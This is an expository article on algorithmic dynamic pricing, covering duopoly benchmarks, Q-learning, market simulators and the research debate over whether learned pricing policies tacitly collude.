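# Dynamic pricing with AI policies trained and tested against simulated competitors

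## The basic model of pricing against rivals

Dynamic pricing is the practice of changing a product's price repeatedly in response to demand, remaining stock or other sellers' prices. Airlines and hotels raise prices as seats and rooms fill, ride-hailing companies raise them when passengers outnumber drivers, and online retailers adjust theirs during the day in response to one another. A shop with thousands of products needs software to set its prices, and the software needs a policy, which is a rule that turns what the seller observes into its next price. A person can write the rule ("one cent below the cheapest competitor"), or a program can learn it. In either case, the results depend partly on how other sellers set their prices, and some of them use pricing software too.

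### One seller, then several

In a simple example, a shop with no competitor pays 1 for each unit it sells and sets a price every morning. At 1.50, it sells to 88% of the people who consider the product and makes 0.44 per person. At 1.80, it sells to 69% and makes 0.55, and at 2.10, it sells to 40% and makes 0.44 again. Profit is the reward here, the number a learning program tries to increase. In reinforcement learning, the method behind many learned policies, the program tries actions (here, prices) and favours those followed by higher reward.

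If nothing carries over from one day to the next, the shop should charge 1.80 every day. Usually, though, today's price affects later sales. A unit sold at a low price today is missing on a busy day next week, and customers who got a discount may wait for another. The seller therefore weighs later rewards against today's using a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each period of delay. With a discount factor of 0, only today's reward counts. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), a study that much later work copies, sets it at 0.95. If each period is a day, a profit of 1 that arrives in two weeks then counts for about 0.49 today, and a profit of 1 every day forever is worth 20 in total.

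The simple answer no longer holds when there is a competitor, even if stock and customers' memories don't matter. How much a shop earns by charging 1.80 depends on the other shop's price, and the other shop's price tomorrow may depend on what this one charges today. A price cut that looks profitable against yesterday's prices can reduce profit once the competitor cuts its price too.

*Dynamic pricing by software agents* (Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald, 2000) gave an early demonstration with five simulated sellers. One policy kept moving its price in the same direction until profit fell, then reversed direction. Another looked up every seller's current price and chose the price that would earn the most until another seller changed theirs. When all five sellers used the first policy, they made 0.039 each. A lone seller that switched to the second policy made 0.069 by pricing just below the other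 four. But when all five switched, they undercut one another in endless cycles and made 0.034 each, less than under the first policy. Testing the second policy only against rivals that kept to the first would have shown the gain to 0.069 but missed the fall to 0.034.

### The two-seller market

Much of the research on learned pricing uses one small market, which Calvano and colleagues built from a standard economic model. Two sellers offer similar products and set their prices at the same moment in each period. The sales of seller i, as a share of all potential customers, are

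q_i = exp((a − p_i)/m) / [exp((a − p_1)/m) + exp((a − p_2)/m) + exp(a0/m)]

where a = 2, a0 = 0, m = 0.25, and each unit costs the seller 1. Economists call this logit demand. The number a stands for the quality of the products, a0 for the appeal of buying nothing, and m for how different the two products seem to customers. When m is tiny, nearly everybody goes to the cheaper seller; as it grows, more people stay with the one they like. (Drop one seller from the formula and it yields the figures for the lone shop above.) There is no stock to run out of and no busy season. In the baseline version nothing moves except the sellers' prices, which makes the market a poor likeness of an airline and a good place to isolate the effect of a rival.

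A seller's best response is the price that earns it most in the current period, given its rival's price. Raising the price brings in more on each unit and drives some customers away. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) works out where the two effects balance. Profit is (p_i − 1) × q_i, and a small price rise changes sales at the rate −q_i(1 − q_i)/m. Setting the total effect on profit to zero gives

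p_i = 1 + 0.25/(1 − q_i).

If the rival charges 1.925, a seller's best response is 1.66. The rival's best response to 1.66 is 1.55, the reply to that is 1.51, then 1.49, and the prices converge to 1.473. At this price, called the Nash price, each seller is making its best response to the other, so neither gains by changing its own price alone in that period. Each serves 47% of the customers and makes a profit of 0.223. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that if the products were identical, the same process would lower prices to cost. Here prices stay above cost because a seller that charges slightly more than its rival still keeps some of its own customers.

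A single owner of both shops would set a higher price. A seller that raises its price alone loses some customers to its rival and others who decide to buy nothing, while an owner of both shops loses only the second group. The condition becomes p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − 2q), where 1 − 2q is the share of people who buy nothing, which gives p = 1.925. This is the monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit. At this price, each product sells to 36% of customers and earns 0.337, about 50% more than at the Nash price.

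Neither benchmark covers what happens when the two prices differ. The formula gives these results for one period:

| First seller's price | Second seller's price | First seller's sales | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.471 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.365 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| 1.66 | 1.925 | 0.624 | 0.412 | 0.200 |
| 1.66 | 1.66 | 0.443 | 0.292 | 0.292 |
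| 1.925 | 1.473 | 0.128 | 0.118 | 0.368 |

### When a price cut pays

When two sellers both charge the monopoly price, each has a reason to undercut the other. If one cuts its price to 1.66 and the other doesn't react, the first seller's daily profit rises from 0.337 to 0.412. If the rival matches the cut the next day, each earns 0.292. With a discount factor of 0.95, one day of matched prices offsets 0.043 of the 0.074 gain, so the cut is still profitable overall, but a second such day makes it a loss. Whether to undercut therefore depends on how the rival reacts, how long the reaction lasts, and how much the seller values future profit.

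Economists use this arithmetic to define collusion as prices that stay above the Nash price because rivals punish a seller who undercuts. Calvano and colleagues require evidence of punishment because high prices alone may show only that sellers haven't noticed that a cut would be profitable. The harshest simple punishment is to respond to one cut by charging the Nash price forever. With the figures above, a seller facing that threat gains from a cut only if its discount factor is below about 0.39. Calvano and colleagues put the threshold for their market at about 40%.

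A rival that lowers its price after a cut may, however, be maximizing today's profit rather than punishing the seller that cut. Tran and Yu (2026), who put language models in charge of the two shops in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, calculate that between the Nash and monopoly prices, a seller's best response falls by 0.36 to 0.44 for every 1.00 the other seller cuts. A firm that considers only today's profit would follow a cut that far. The deviation test therefore forces one seller to cut its price, then measures how far its rival follows and whether the cut was profitable. If prices stay high because a rival has overlooked a profitable cut, any seller that finds the cut can profit from it, but undercutting is dangerous if punishment is keeping prices high.

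### The price index

To compare results, researchers place prices on a scale between the two benchmarks:

price index = (average price − Nash price) / (monopoly price − Nash price).

In this market the denominator is 0.452. Two sellers who both charge 1.473 score 0, two who charge 1.925 score 1, and two who charge 1.66 score 0.41. The index can go below 0 or above 1. For example, two sellers who charge 2.00, which is above the monopoly price, score 1.17. The index is a ratio, so the benchmarks stay at 0 and 1 if every amount is converted to another currency.

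Calvano and colleagues also report a similar measure that uses profits instead of prices, and the two differ in the middle of the scale. Sellers who price halfway between the benchmarks, at about 1.70, have a price index of 0.5 but collect 71% of the extra profit, because profit flattens out near the monopoly price. At a price of 2.00, the profit measure is 0.96. "70% of the way to monopoly" can therefore describe quite different prices, depending on which measure the researchers used.

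Small values of the profit measure also need careful interpretation, because many programs can choose only from a fixed list of prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) uses the same list as Calvano and colleagues, 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97, and the exact Nash price falls between two of them. If competing sellers settle on the nearest price above it, the profit measure is about 12% even without collusion. If they settle on the nearest price below it, the measure is about −2%. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) uses 33 prices in the same market, and its list includes both benchmarks.

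### Why sellers simulate

A seller could in principle learn its policy in its own live shop, but every wrong price costs money. When the rival charges 1.473, a day spent trying 1.925 earns a profit of 0.118 instead of 0.223, and a learner may need a great many such days. Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. At a middling setting, their programs took 850,000 periods on average to settle down, which is more than two thousand years at one price a day.

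A new competitor adds to the cost of training. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with opponents they had never met, the programs learned to coordinate again, and faster than in the original training. But as *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* points out, this still took tens of thousands of periods at live prices, which meant lost profit.

Live trading also has a drawback that no budget can remove. A shop that cuts its price on Tuesday can see what its rival charges on Wednesday, but not what the rival would have charged without the cut. Randomising live prices to find out brings its own difficulties.

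A simulator deals with both problems. It is a program that simulates customers and rivals and returns the sales and profit each price would bring. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes researchers who control the process that generates their data and can produce millions of runs at negligible extra cost. They can also stop a run and copy it. For their deviation tests, Tran and Yu clone the market mid-run, force a price cut in the clone, and let both versions continue with the same random draws. If both sellers were charging 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63 in the clone, a rival that then charges 1.63 in the clone but 1.81 in the original has fully matched the cut, and only the forced cut can explain the difference. Testing a live policy that nobody can copy would require a replica of its market or a less precise comparison across similar markets.

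The easiest way to get simulated rivals is self-play, in which a policy trains against copies of itself. Cross-play tests the finished policy against rivals it did not encounter in training, which is closer to what it will face in a live market.

Researchers also score policies by regret, which is how much less a policy earned than the best single fixed action would have earned in hindsight. For example, suppose a seller and its rival both hold their prices at 1.925 for ten days, and the seller earns 3.375. A constant price of 1.66 against the same rival prices would have earned 4.117, so the seller's regret is 0.742. But this calculation keeps the rival's prices fixed. If the rival had matched the lower price from the second day on, 1.66 would have earned only 3.044, less than the seller actually earned. Regret is therefore a fair measure when rivals ignore the seller's price, but it can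 be badly misleading when they respond to it.

### The pricebots

Research on simulated price competition dates back to the late 1990s, when little of the pricing software it studied existed yet. Working at IBM, Greenwald and Kephart predicted in *Shopbots and Pricebots* (1999) that price-comparison programs would force sellers to adopt "pricebots", agents that set prices to maximise profit. Most customers in their simulated market bought from the cheapest seller, so a slightly lower price won nearly all of them, and sellers that kept choosing their best response never reached stable prices. Prices fell to a floor, jumped back to the top and fell again. Kephart and colleagues tried using Q-learning to make sellers consider future profits. Against one fixed best-responding rival, the learner discovered that it could shorten a price war by cutting its price sharply, which raised both sellers'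 profits. *Multi-Agent Dynamic Pricing in a Blockchain Protocol Using Gaussian Bandits* (2022) credits Tesauro and Kephart's *Pricing in Agent Economies Using Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2002) with the first use of reinforcement learning in pricing, though Kephart and colleagues had described such simulations two years earlier. Training two learners at once was harder. When future profits carried substantial weight, their policies came close to an asymmetric solution that favoured one seller, then kept fluctuating around it. Kephart and Tesauro called this result "pseudo-convergent" in *Pseudo-Convergent Q-Learning by Competitive Pricebots* (2000). Sridharan and Tesauro gave the underlying reason in *Multi-Agent Q-Learning and Regression Trees for Automated Pricing Decisions*. Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best policy only in a market that stays the same, but each seller's learning keeps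 changing the market that the others are trying to learn.

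## Building the simulated market and its sellers

The builder of a simulator decides how customers respond to prices, when sellers can change them, what each seller sees, and who the rivals are. Any of these choices can change which policy performs best, and many researchers make them without data. Gerpott and Berends (2022), in *Competitive pricing on online markets*, reviewed 132 articles and found that only 18% used empirical evidence to test their hypotheses. Another 23% relied on simulated data or numerical examples, and 59% used neither.

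### How customers respond to prices

The simplest way to model demand is with a formula, such as the logit demand of the two-seller market. The builder knows every number in the formula and can calculate exactly the Nash and monopoly prices that the price index requires. But the formula also determines how intense the competition is. In the two-seller market, a seller that charges 10% more than the Nash price loses about 30% of its sales, whereas it would lose all of them if every customer bought from the cheaper seller. The builder can't tell from the simulator alone which of these is closer to what would happen to a real shop.

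The alternative is to fit a model to sales records. The model learns to predict a product's weekly sales from its price, the season and recent sales, and its predictions take the place of customers in the simulation. This accounts for holidays, slow sellers and much else that a short formula leaves out. But the records cover only the prices the shop charged, and the shop did not set those prices at random.

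Suppose a manager raises a product's price for the week its manufacturer plans to advertise it, and sales go up anyway. A model without data on the advertising will associate the higher sales with the higher price. Economists call this problem endogeneity, meaning that the price depends on the same things that drive demand. As *Personalized Pricing with Invalid Instrumental Variables* (2023) explains, records from a firm that charges more when demand is strong overstate the revenue a high price earns. Fisher, Gallino and Li (2016), in *Competition-Based Dynamic Pricing in Online Retailing*, fitted a standard choice model to a Chinese online retailer's past sales and found that 5 of its 15 best-selling baby bottles appeared to sell better at higher prices. The error can also go the other way. If a shop discounts every December, when demand is already high, its records will overstate how much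 the discounts raise sales.

A demand model can predict accurately and still be unreliable for setting prices. *Counterfactual Inference for Consumer Choice Across Many Product Categories* (2019) gives the example of a model that predicts hotel demand very well on data held back from training. The model is a poor guide to what the hotel should charge, because a new way of pricing changes the pattern it learned.

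Bertsimas and Kallus (2016), in *The Power and Limits of Predictive Approaches to Observational-Data-Driven Optimization*, constructed a sharper example. A campus shop buys hoodies for $19 and has sold them at either $20 or $28. Two consultants, Alice and Bob, each build a demand model that reproduces the sales records exactly. Alice assumes that demand was the same on $20 days as on $28 days, and calculates that a price of $20 earns $1.11 a day and $28 earns $1.00. Bob assumes that the shop charged $20 on days when demand was stronger. In his model, a $28 price would have brought a sale on 19% of the $20 days, compared with 11% of the $28 days. He calculates that $20 earns $1.07 a day and $28 earns $1.36. More records of the same kind can't settle the argument, because Alice and Bob disagree only about what would have happened each day at the price the shop didn't charge.

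Setting some prices at random can show how price affects sales, because random prices don't depend on how busy the day is. Fisher and colleagues did this for a month, keeping prices within 10% of a reference price, and found that sales fell as prices rose for 13 of the 15 bottles. They also tried the usual statistical alternative, which uses only price changes caused by something unrelated to demand, such as wholesale costs. Costs changed too rarely for this to help, and the method wrongly estimated that sales rose with price for six bottles. For chains that change each price only a few times, *Causal Multi-Task Demand Learning* (2026) pools records from many stores or products, but it still needs two prices for each store or product that were not reactions to demand.

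Random prices reveal how customers respond to the shop's own price. A simulator with rivals also needs data on where customers go when they leave, but competitors don't publish their sales. Fisher and colleagues used stockouts to estimate this. When a competitor runs out of a bottle, the jump in the retailer's sales indicates how many customers the competitor had been serving. If those customers buy the same bottle instead of a different one, they are comparing shops, and the retailer needs to watch that competitor's price closely. The method assumes that products don't run out because of a surge in popularity that is still going on. It also can't be used for competitors without stockouts, and two of the four had none during the month.

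### When prices change and what sellers see

A simulator exaggerates the reward for undercutting if its rivals respond more slowly than real sellers do. In the two-seller market, the cut from 1.925 to 1.66 gained 0.074 on the first day because the rival could not respond until the next morning. If the rival had matched the cut at midday, the gain would have been about 0.015.

Real price changes also tend to bunch together. Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, point out that marketplaces limit how often software can request and update prices, which pushes sellers towards updating in periodic batches. They also note that many repricers (commercial programs that change an online seller's prices automatically) reset prices at night. A simulator in which each seller changes its prices at an independent random time does not reproduce this bunching.

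Many simulations assume that sellers see every rival's price. *Parameter-Adaptive Dynamic Pricing* (2025) describes this as often unrealistic. Light and Wang explain that an Amazon seller may also compete with other websites and local shops, which are hard to track.

Prices in a simulated market depend partly on what its sellers can observe. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) studied sellers that each fit a demand curve to their own prices and sales, ignoring rivals' prices, and then charge the price that the curve implies is most profitable. Suppose such a seller has no costs and makes 10 sales when both its price and its rival's are zero. It loses 2 sales for every 1.00 it adds to its price and gains 1 for every 1.00 its rival adds. If the two prices have been rising and falling together, the seller will estimate a loss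 of only 1 sale per 1.00 and charge 5.00, which is the monopoly price. The Nash price is 3.33. Baek and colleagues prove that prices can start moving together even when the sellers' initial random prices were independent. They also simulated 801 Boston rentals using demand estimates from the real market. Across a wide range of starting prices, most rents ended above the Nash level, and most of the increase came within 50 rounds. No seller was punishing another, so a high price index in such a simulator isn't evidence of collusion.

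Light and Wang obtain a different result from similar sellers. Independent price tests lead to the Nash price, but prices rise above it when sellers who cannot see one another's prices test in step. In some markets where sellers see only some of their rivals, prices fall below the Nash price. The results differ because Light and Wang's sellers keep testing random prices, whereas those of Baek and colleagues stop after an opening phase, a difference that a builder could easily treat as a minor setting.

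### Five kinds of rival

The rivals are the hardest part to get right, because a builder has to supply their behaviour in situations that may never have occurred.

| Rival | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule, such as undercutting or matching the cheapest offer | Whether a policy beats common repricing tactics | What the rival's owner would do after losing money |
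| A rule estimated from observed price reactions | How one particular competitor has reacted so far | Its reaction to untried prices, or after it changes its software |
| A copy of the policy | What happens if every seller installs the same software | How the policy does against other software |
| An independent learner | Whether a policy still earns money once rivals adapt | How quickly real competitors adapt |
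| A language model | How a seller steered by written instructions might price | How it would price with another model or other instructions |

Copies of the same learning program may also reach high prices only because they always charge the same price. Baek and colleagues describe earlier work in which two sellers ran the same program in a market without random noise. If the program itself uses no randomness either, the two charge identical prices from the third round on. Neither copy ever observes what happens when it undercuts the other, so the best price they can find together is the monopoly price. Two real shops would almost never match so perfectly. Adding noise to demand, or starting the copies from different histories, is an easy way to check whether a high price depends on this exact matching.

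Language models need no training in the market before they can set a price, which makes them easy to add as rivals.

### Price Wars, an open marketplace

In 2017 Serth, Podlesny and colleagues at the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam released Price Wars, a platform on which anyone can enter a pricing program against others. *An Interactive Platform to Simulate Dynamic Pricing Competition on Online Marketplaces* describes its simulated market, which is designed to resemble Amazon or eBay. The market runs in continuous time, so a merchant can check it and change a price at any moment, subject to a limit on updates. Merchants see the price and quality of every offer but only their own sales. Customers arrive at random and follow a mixture of buying habits that the user sets. Some take the cheapest offer, while others weigh price against quality, using weights derived from a large bookseller's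 Amazon data. Merchants receive a random replacement for each item they sell, so skill at ordering stock doesn't affect the comparison of pricing programs.

Five of the platform's built-in merchants follow fixed rules. One is always the cheapest, one is always the second cheapest, one picks at random among the three lowest positions, and one never changes its price. The "two-bound" merchant undercuts the cheapest competitor until the price reaches a floor, then jumps back to a ceiling. The sixth learns from data. It estimates the probability of a sale from features such as its price rank, the number of competitors and its distance from the cheapest offer, then picks the price with the highest expected short-term profit.

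After all six merchants had competed for 20 minutes, the data-driven merchant had made a profit of 1,826, the two-bound merchant 1,449, and the other four between 586 and 818. The data-driven merchant also won every one-on-one match against a rule-based merchant. But it was the only data-driven merchant, and none of the rules adapted to it. Serth and colleagues say that further tests should pit data-driven merchants against each other. Until someone runs those tests, the result supports only the claim that a program that learns what customers want can beat five fixed rules.

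A 2018 extension made merchants order their own stock and pay to store it. Schlosser, Walther and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Inventory Management and Dynamic Pricing Competition on Online Marketplaces*, report a contest between a data-driven merchant and two rule-based ones:

| Merchant | Revenue | Ordering costs | Storage costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-driven | 3,547 | 2,800 | 213 | 534 |
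| Rule-based A | 4,064 | 3,385 | 364 | 315 |
| Rule-based B | 3,845 | 3,200 | 152 | 493 |

In this contest, the data-driven strategy led the better rule by only 8%, although Schlosser and colleagues write that such strategies "vastly outperform" rules once they have enough data. The ranking by revenue is the reverse of the ranking by profit, so a builder who leaves out stock and uses revenue as the reward could select the least profitable of the three strategies.

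The platform's code is still public, in a GitHub repository under the name hpi-epic, and a new merchant takes a few lines of Python.

### Learning a rival's reactions by probing it

Simulated rivals that follow fixed rules are useful only if real competitors follow the same rules. In *Pricing Competition in a Duopoly with Self-adapting Strategies*, Kaminsky, Maltenberger and colleagues at the same institute tried to learn a competitor's rule from its behaviour. Their market has two sellers with identical products, no costs and 20 possible prices, from 1 to 20. One customer arrives per period and buys from the cheaper seller with probability 1 − (lower price)/21. The sellers take turns setting prices, with the second responding halfway through each period.

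The learner keeps a table that counts how often the rival responded to each of the learner's prices with each of its own. If the rival answered a price of 12 with 11 on eight occasions and with 14 on two, the learner puts the probabilities at 80% and 20%. It then calculates the long-run value V of facing any rival price b:

V(b) = max over a of Σ P(b′ given a) × [expected profit this period + 0.99 × V(b′)]

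Here a is the learner's price, b′ is the rival's reply, and 0.99 is the discount factor. The expected profit covers half a period against b and half against b′. The formula therefore includes both the sales a price cut wins now and the profit lost when the rival responds to it.

The table starts out empty, and the learner fills it by trying prices. Kaminsky and colleagues compared two ways of doing so. "Assurance" tries untested prices for a set number of periods, whatever they earn. "Incentive" adds imaginary observations to the table, in which the rival gave the reply that suits the learner best. With one imaginary observation per price, the learner expects that best reply to any untested price. It lowers the probability of that reply to one half after one bad reply, and to one fifth after four. The learner therefore explores prices that might be profitable and drops them if they turn out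 not to be.

Against a rival that always undercut by 1, Assurance found the best policy after trying each of the 20 prices once. Learning how to price against a rival that mixed undercutting with price rises took longer. Kaminsky and colleagues preferred Incentive because it lost less profit while learning. Neither method generalises from one price to its neighbours, so the learner can't use a rival's replies to 9 and 11 to predict its reply to 10. If prices were set in cents, the table would take far too long to fill.

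Two such learners then played each other, each reducing the weight of its older observations by a fifth at every update. One finished exploring sooner and led at first. It was also the first to find that raising its price paid off once undercutting had driven prices down, and the other learned to hold its own price low and wait for the increase. By period 1,000 neither policy was changing, and the waiting seller stayed ahead. The two programs differed only in when they updated, so a builder who compares two learners should swap their positions before declaring a winner. A learner that kept all its observations heavily beat one that erased its table at every update, but lost to one that halved the weight of old observations.

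The learners settled on a shared high price only after Kaminsky and colleagues overwrote one entry by hand, so that one seller always answered a price of 11 with 11. From about period 250, the other seller did the same.

### A benchmark with fitted demand

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing in Supply Chains* (Hazenberg, Ma and colleagues, 2025) bases its simulated customers on a British online gift retailer's sales records from December 2009 to December 2011. The researchers used these records to train LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees, to predict each product's weekly sales. The model explained 74% of the variation in test data and 59% in cross-validation.

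Hazenberg and colleagues then had four sellers of the same five products compete for 104 simulated weeks, and repeated this for 30 rounds. The sellers used either fixed rules or one of three learning methods. With MADQN, each seller learns independently, using a neural-network form of Q-learning. QMIX combines the sellers' separate value estimates into a joint one. MADDPG gives each seller its own price-setting network but trains it with information about all the sellers, which real competitors wouldn't share. The learners' reward was the change in revenue minus a penalty for unstable prices. The fixed rules included charging a constant markup, slightly undercutting the average competitor, and charging more in busy seasons.

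| All four sellers use | Mean revenue per seller | Average weekly price change | "Nash proximity" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | £22,817 | 1.1% | 0.85 |
| MADDPG | £89,861 | 1.5% | 0.86 |
| QMIX | £393,121 | 2.4% | 0.81 |
| MADQN | £997,669 | 3.6% | 0.58 |

The 44-fold increase in revenue is suspiciously large, and the demand model explains much of it. Its price elasticity, the percentage change in sales for each 1% increase in price, is −0.072. A seller that raises its price by 10% therefore loses only 0.7% of its sales, compared with 30% in the two-seller market, so almost every price increase raises revenue. Hazenberg and colleagues acknowledge that MADQN and QMIX exploited this by raising prices. They regard such weak price sensitivity as typical of gifts, but they had no random price changes to confirm it, so the estimate may partly reflect how the retailer set its prices. The records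 also come from a single shop and contain no competitors' prices, so they can't show how customers would divide among four sellers.

Hazenberg and colleagues write that MADQN and QMIX began by choosing every action at random and multiplied the share of random actions by 0.995 after each round. After 30 rounds, 86% of actions would still be random. If the software worked as they describe, most of the price changes attributed to learning were random, and the revenue is weak evidence about the methods. The significance test compared four sellers with four others and gave p = 0.125, the lowest value it can produce with four pairs, so it could not have reached the usual 0.05 threshold.

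The "Nash proximity" column measures only how steady prices are. The formula is 1 minus ten times the average price change, with a minimum of 0, so a seller that never changed its price would score a perfect 1 whatever that price was. The benchmark is still useful because it shows that real sales data alone don't make a simulator realistic.

### What to compare with real data

Before trusting a simulator, its builder can make these comparisons with the real market:

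- Change some live prices at random by 5% or 10%, and compare the change in sales with what the simulator predicts. If the simulated elasticity is between 0 and −1, the simulator implies that the shop could raise its price and earn more from fewer sales, which calls for strong evidence.
- Look at days when a competitor ran out of stock or changed its price. The shop's own sales should move by about as much in the simulator as they did in the records.
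- Count how often competitors change prices, and at what hours. The four that Fisher and colleagues tracked had a new price on between 1.9% and 19.5% of days.
- Count how often they follow. One major competitor in the same data matched the direction of only 11 of 91 price increases and 9 of 75 cuts, so a simulated rival that answers every move would be badly wrong for that market.
- Remove from each simulated seller's view anything its real counterpart can't see, starting with rivals' sales.
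- Check that ordering, storage and marketplace fees appear in the reward, and that products can run out.
- Replay a past month twice. In the first replay, use the prices that all sellers really charged and compare sales, which tests the demand model alone. In the second, let the simulated rivals choose their own prices and compare those with the recorded ones.

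## Training a pricing policy with Q-learning

Q-learning builds a pricing policy from the profits a simulator returns for each price a seller tries. The learner keeps a table with a row for each situation it can face and a column for each price it can charge. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted profit from charging price a in situation s and pricing as well as possible afterwards. To set a price, the learner finds the row for its current situation and picks the price with the highest entry.

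In the two-seller market of Calvano and colleagues, the situation is the pair of prices from the previous period. With 15 possible prices, the table has 225 rows and 15 columns, or 3,375 entries.

### One update in numbers

After each period, the learner corrects the entry for the price it has just charged:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit the learner has just earned, and s′ is the new situation, which includes the prices both sellers have just charged. max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry in the row for s′ and estimates the learner's total profit from then on. δ is the discount factor, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the new evidence.

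Suppose both sellers charged 1.93 yesterday, the listed price closest to the monopoly price. Today the learner tries 1.66, the rival stays at 1.93, and the learner earns 0.414. Calvano and colleagues start each entry at the discounted profit its price would earn against a rival that always chose its price at random. The starting entry for 1.66 is 6.153, and the highest starting entry in every row is 6.278, for a price of 1.58. With a discount factor of 0.95, the bracket equals 0.414 + 0.95 × 6.278 = 6.378. With a learning rate of 0.15, the new entry is 0.85 × 6.153 + 0.15 × 6.378 = 6.187, so the estimated value of the price cut rises slightly.

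The rival may later learn to respond to such cuts with a low price of its own. The learner then earns less in the situation that follows a cut, and the highest entry in that row might drop to 6.000. The next time the learner cuts from 1.93 to 1.66, it again earns 0.414 that day, but the bracket is now only 6.114 and the entry falls to 6.176. The rival's reaction has lowered the estimated value of the cut, although the immediate profit hasn't changed, so the learner can learn to avoid punishment even though nothing in the program represents punishment.

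### Exploration and a rival that also learns

A learner that always picked the highest entry would never find out whether the other prices had become better. Calvano and colleagues therefore make it choose a random price with probability exp(−βt), where t is the number of periods so far and β sets how fast that probability falls. In their main experiment β is 0.000004, so the probability is 67% after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million. Random choices alone take the learner to each entry about 20 times.

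Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that Q-learning finds the best policy if the market doesn't change and the learner keeps trying every price in every situation while gradually experimenting less. The guarantee fails when a rival is also learning, because the rival's changing policy changes the market. Against a rival that prices at random, a price of 1.66 earns 0.308 on average. It earns 0.414 if the rival stays at 1.93, but 0.232 if the rival has moved to 1.54. The correct Q-table entry for 1.66 therefore depends on the rival's current policy. Each seller's random prices also add noise to the other's learning.

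No general theorem guarantees that two such learners will converge, or that the policies they converge to will be good. Researchers therefore have to run the simulation and examine the results.

### What two Q-learners settled on

Calvano and colleagues ended a session when neither seller's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 periods in a row. They tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, with 1,000 sessions for each. Nearly all the sessions settled, after 400,000 to several million periods.

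The sellers' average profit was 70% to 90% of the way from the Nash level to the monopoly level, depending on the combination, and 85% in the main experiment. Both sellers settled on the same constant price in only 28% of sessions. That price was most often 1.78, a price index of 0.68, and three quarters of these prices lay between 1.70 and 1.85. In another 37% of sessions the sellers held constant but different prices, and in the rest their prices cycled, usually over two periods.

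Prices were high only when the learners gave enough weight to future profits and could observe past prices. With the discount factor reduced to 0.35, the profit measure fell to 16%, close to the 12% that the list of prices can produce by itself. Learners without access to past prices also ended only slightly above 12%. We would expect both results if the threat of a future price war keeps prices high, since a seller with no memory can't punish a rival's price cut, and a seller that heavily discounts future profits has little reason to avoid punishment.

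Changes to the market weakened the result without removing it:

| Market | Profit measure |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| Two sellers, one with half the cost | 76% |
| Large random swings in demand | 70% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 60% |

The last row is probably the most relevant to an online marketplace, where sellers come and go. Each seller's policy was the best available against the other's in fewer than a tenth of those sessions, and undercutting was profitable in a sizeable share of cases. The arrangements were also specific to the pair that had learned them. When sellers were matched with new partners, the profit measure dropped from 85% to about 20% before they adapted.

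### The forced price cut

To check that the programs hadn't missed a profitable price cut, Calvano and colleagues forced one of two trained sellers to cut its price for a single period, then let both policies set prices again. Demand wasn't random and the sellers had stopped experimenting, so any later price change had to come from the cut. Noisier simulations need paired copies of the market to isolate this effect.

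In the period after the cut, the rival lowered its price from 1.78 to about 1.54. The seller that had made the cut also charged about 1.54 once it regained control of its price. Both sellers then raised their prices, usually returning to their old levels within five to seven periods. The seller that cut first lost 3% to 4% of its discounted profit on average, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

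The rival dropped its price to about 1.54 almost regardless of the size of the first seller's cut, whether to 1.74 or to 1.43. A rival interested only in its current profit would have charged 1.59 in response to 1.74 and about 1.46 in response to 1.43. After the cut to 1.74, both sellers went well below that price, which is hard to explain except as a price war. After a cut to 1.66, the rival's response could be either a price war or an attempt to maximize current profit, because the most profitable immediate response is 1.55.

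### The dispute over what the experiment shows

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, object that a price war followed by a recovery doesn't prove collusion. They reduce the market to two prices, the Nash price and the monopoly price, so that each seller has only 16 possible policies, few enough to examine every pair.

In their counterexample, two sellers charge the high price, and each has a policy of charging the low price only after the first seller has undercut the second. If an experimenter forces the first seller to cut its price, both charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one, which looks exactly like punishment and forgiveness. The cut immediately earns the first seller an extra 0.030 but costs it 0.115 in the next period.

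But if the second seller undercuts, it is not punished. It could gain the extra 0.030 and then return to the high price, but it has not learned to do so. Forcing each seller in turn to cut its price would expose this mistake, which a deviation test on only one seller could miss.

Den Boer and colleagues then trained Q-learners in the two-price market and looked at which policies they reached. Three pairs of policies are stable, in the sense that neither seller can gain by changing its own:

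- Both always charge the Nash price. This was the outcome in 3.6% of sessions.
- Both charge the high price until somebody cuts, and the low price forever after. This took 2.4%.
- Both charge the high price if they charged the same price last time, and the low price otherwise. A cut then brings one period of low prices before both sellers go back up. This took 41%.

The remaining 53% ended in unstable pairs of policies, where at least one seller could have done better by switching to another policy. Yet both sellers were charging the monopoly price about 75% of the time, so a good part of the high pricing was not sustained by an effective threat of retaliation.

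The analysis also helps explain why learning is slow. While the rival is pricing mostly at random, threats are useless because the rival will undercut by accident. The third pair of policies becomes stable only once fewer than 29% of prices are random. Even then, both learners must happen to try the high price together often enough, and at about the same time, for each to learn that it is profitable.

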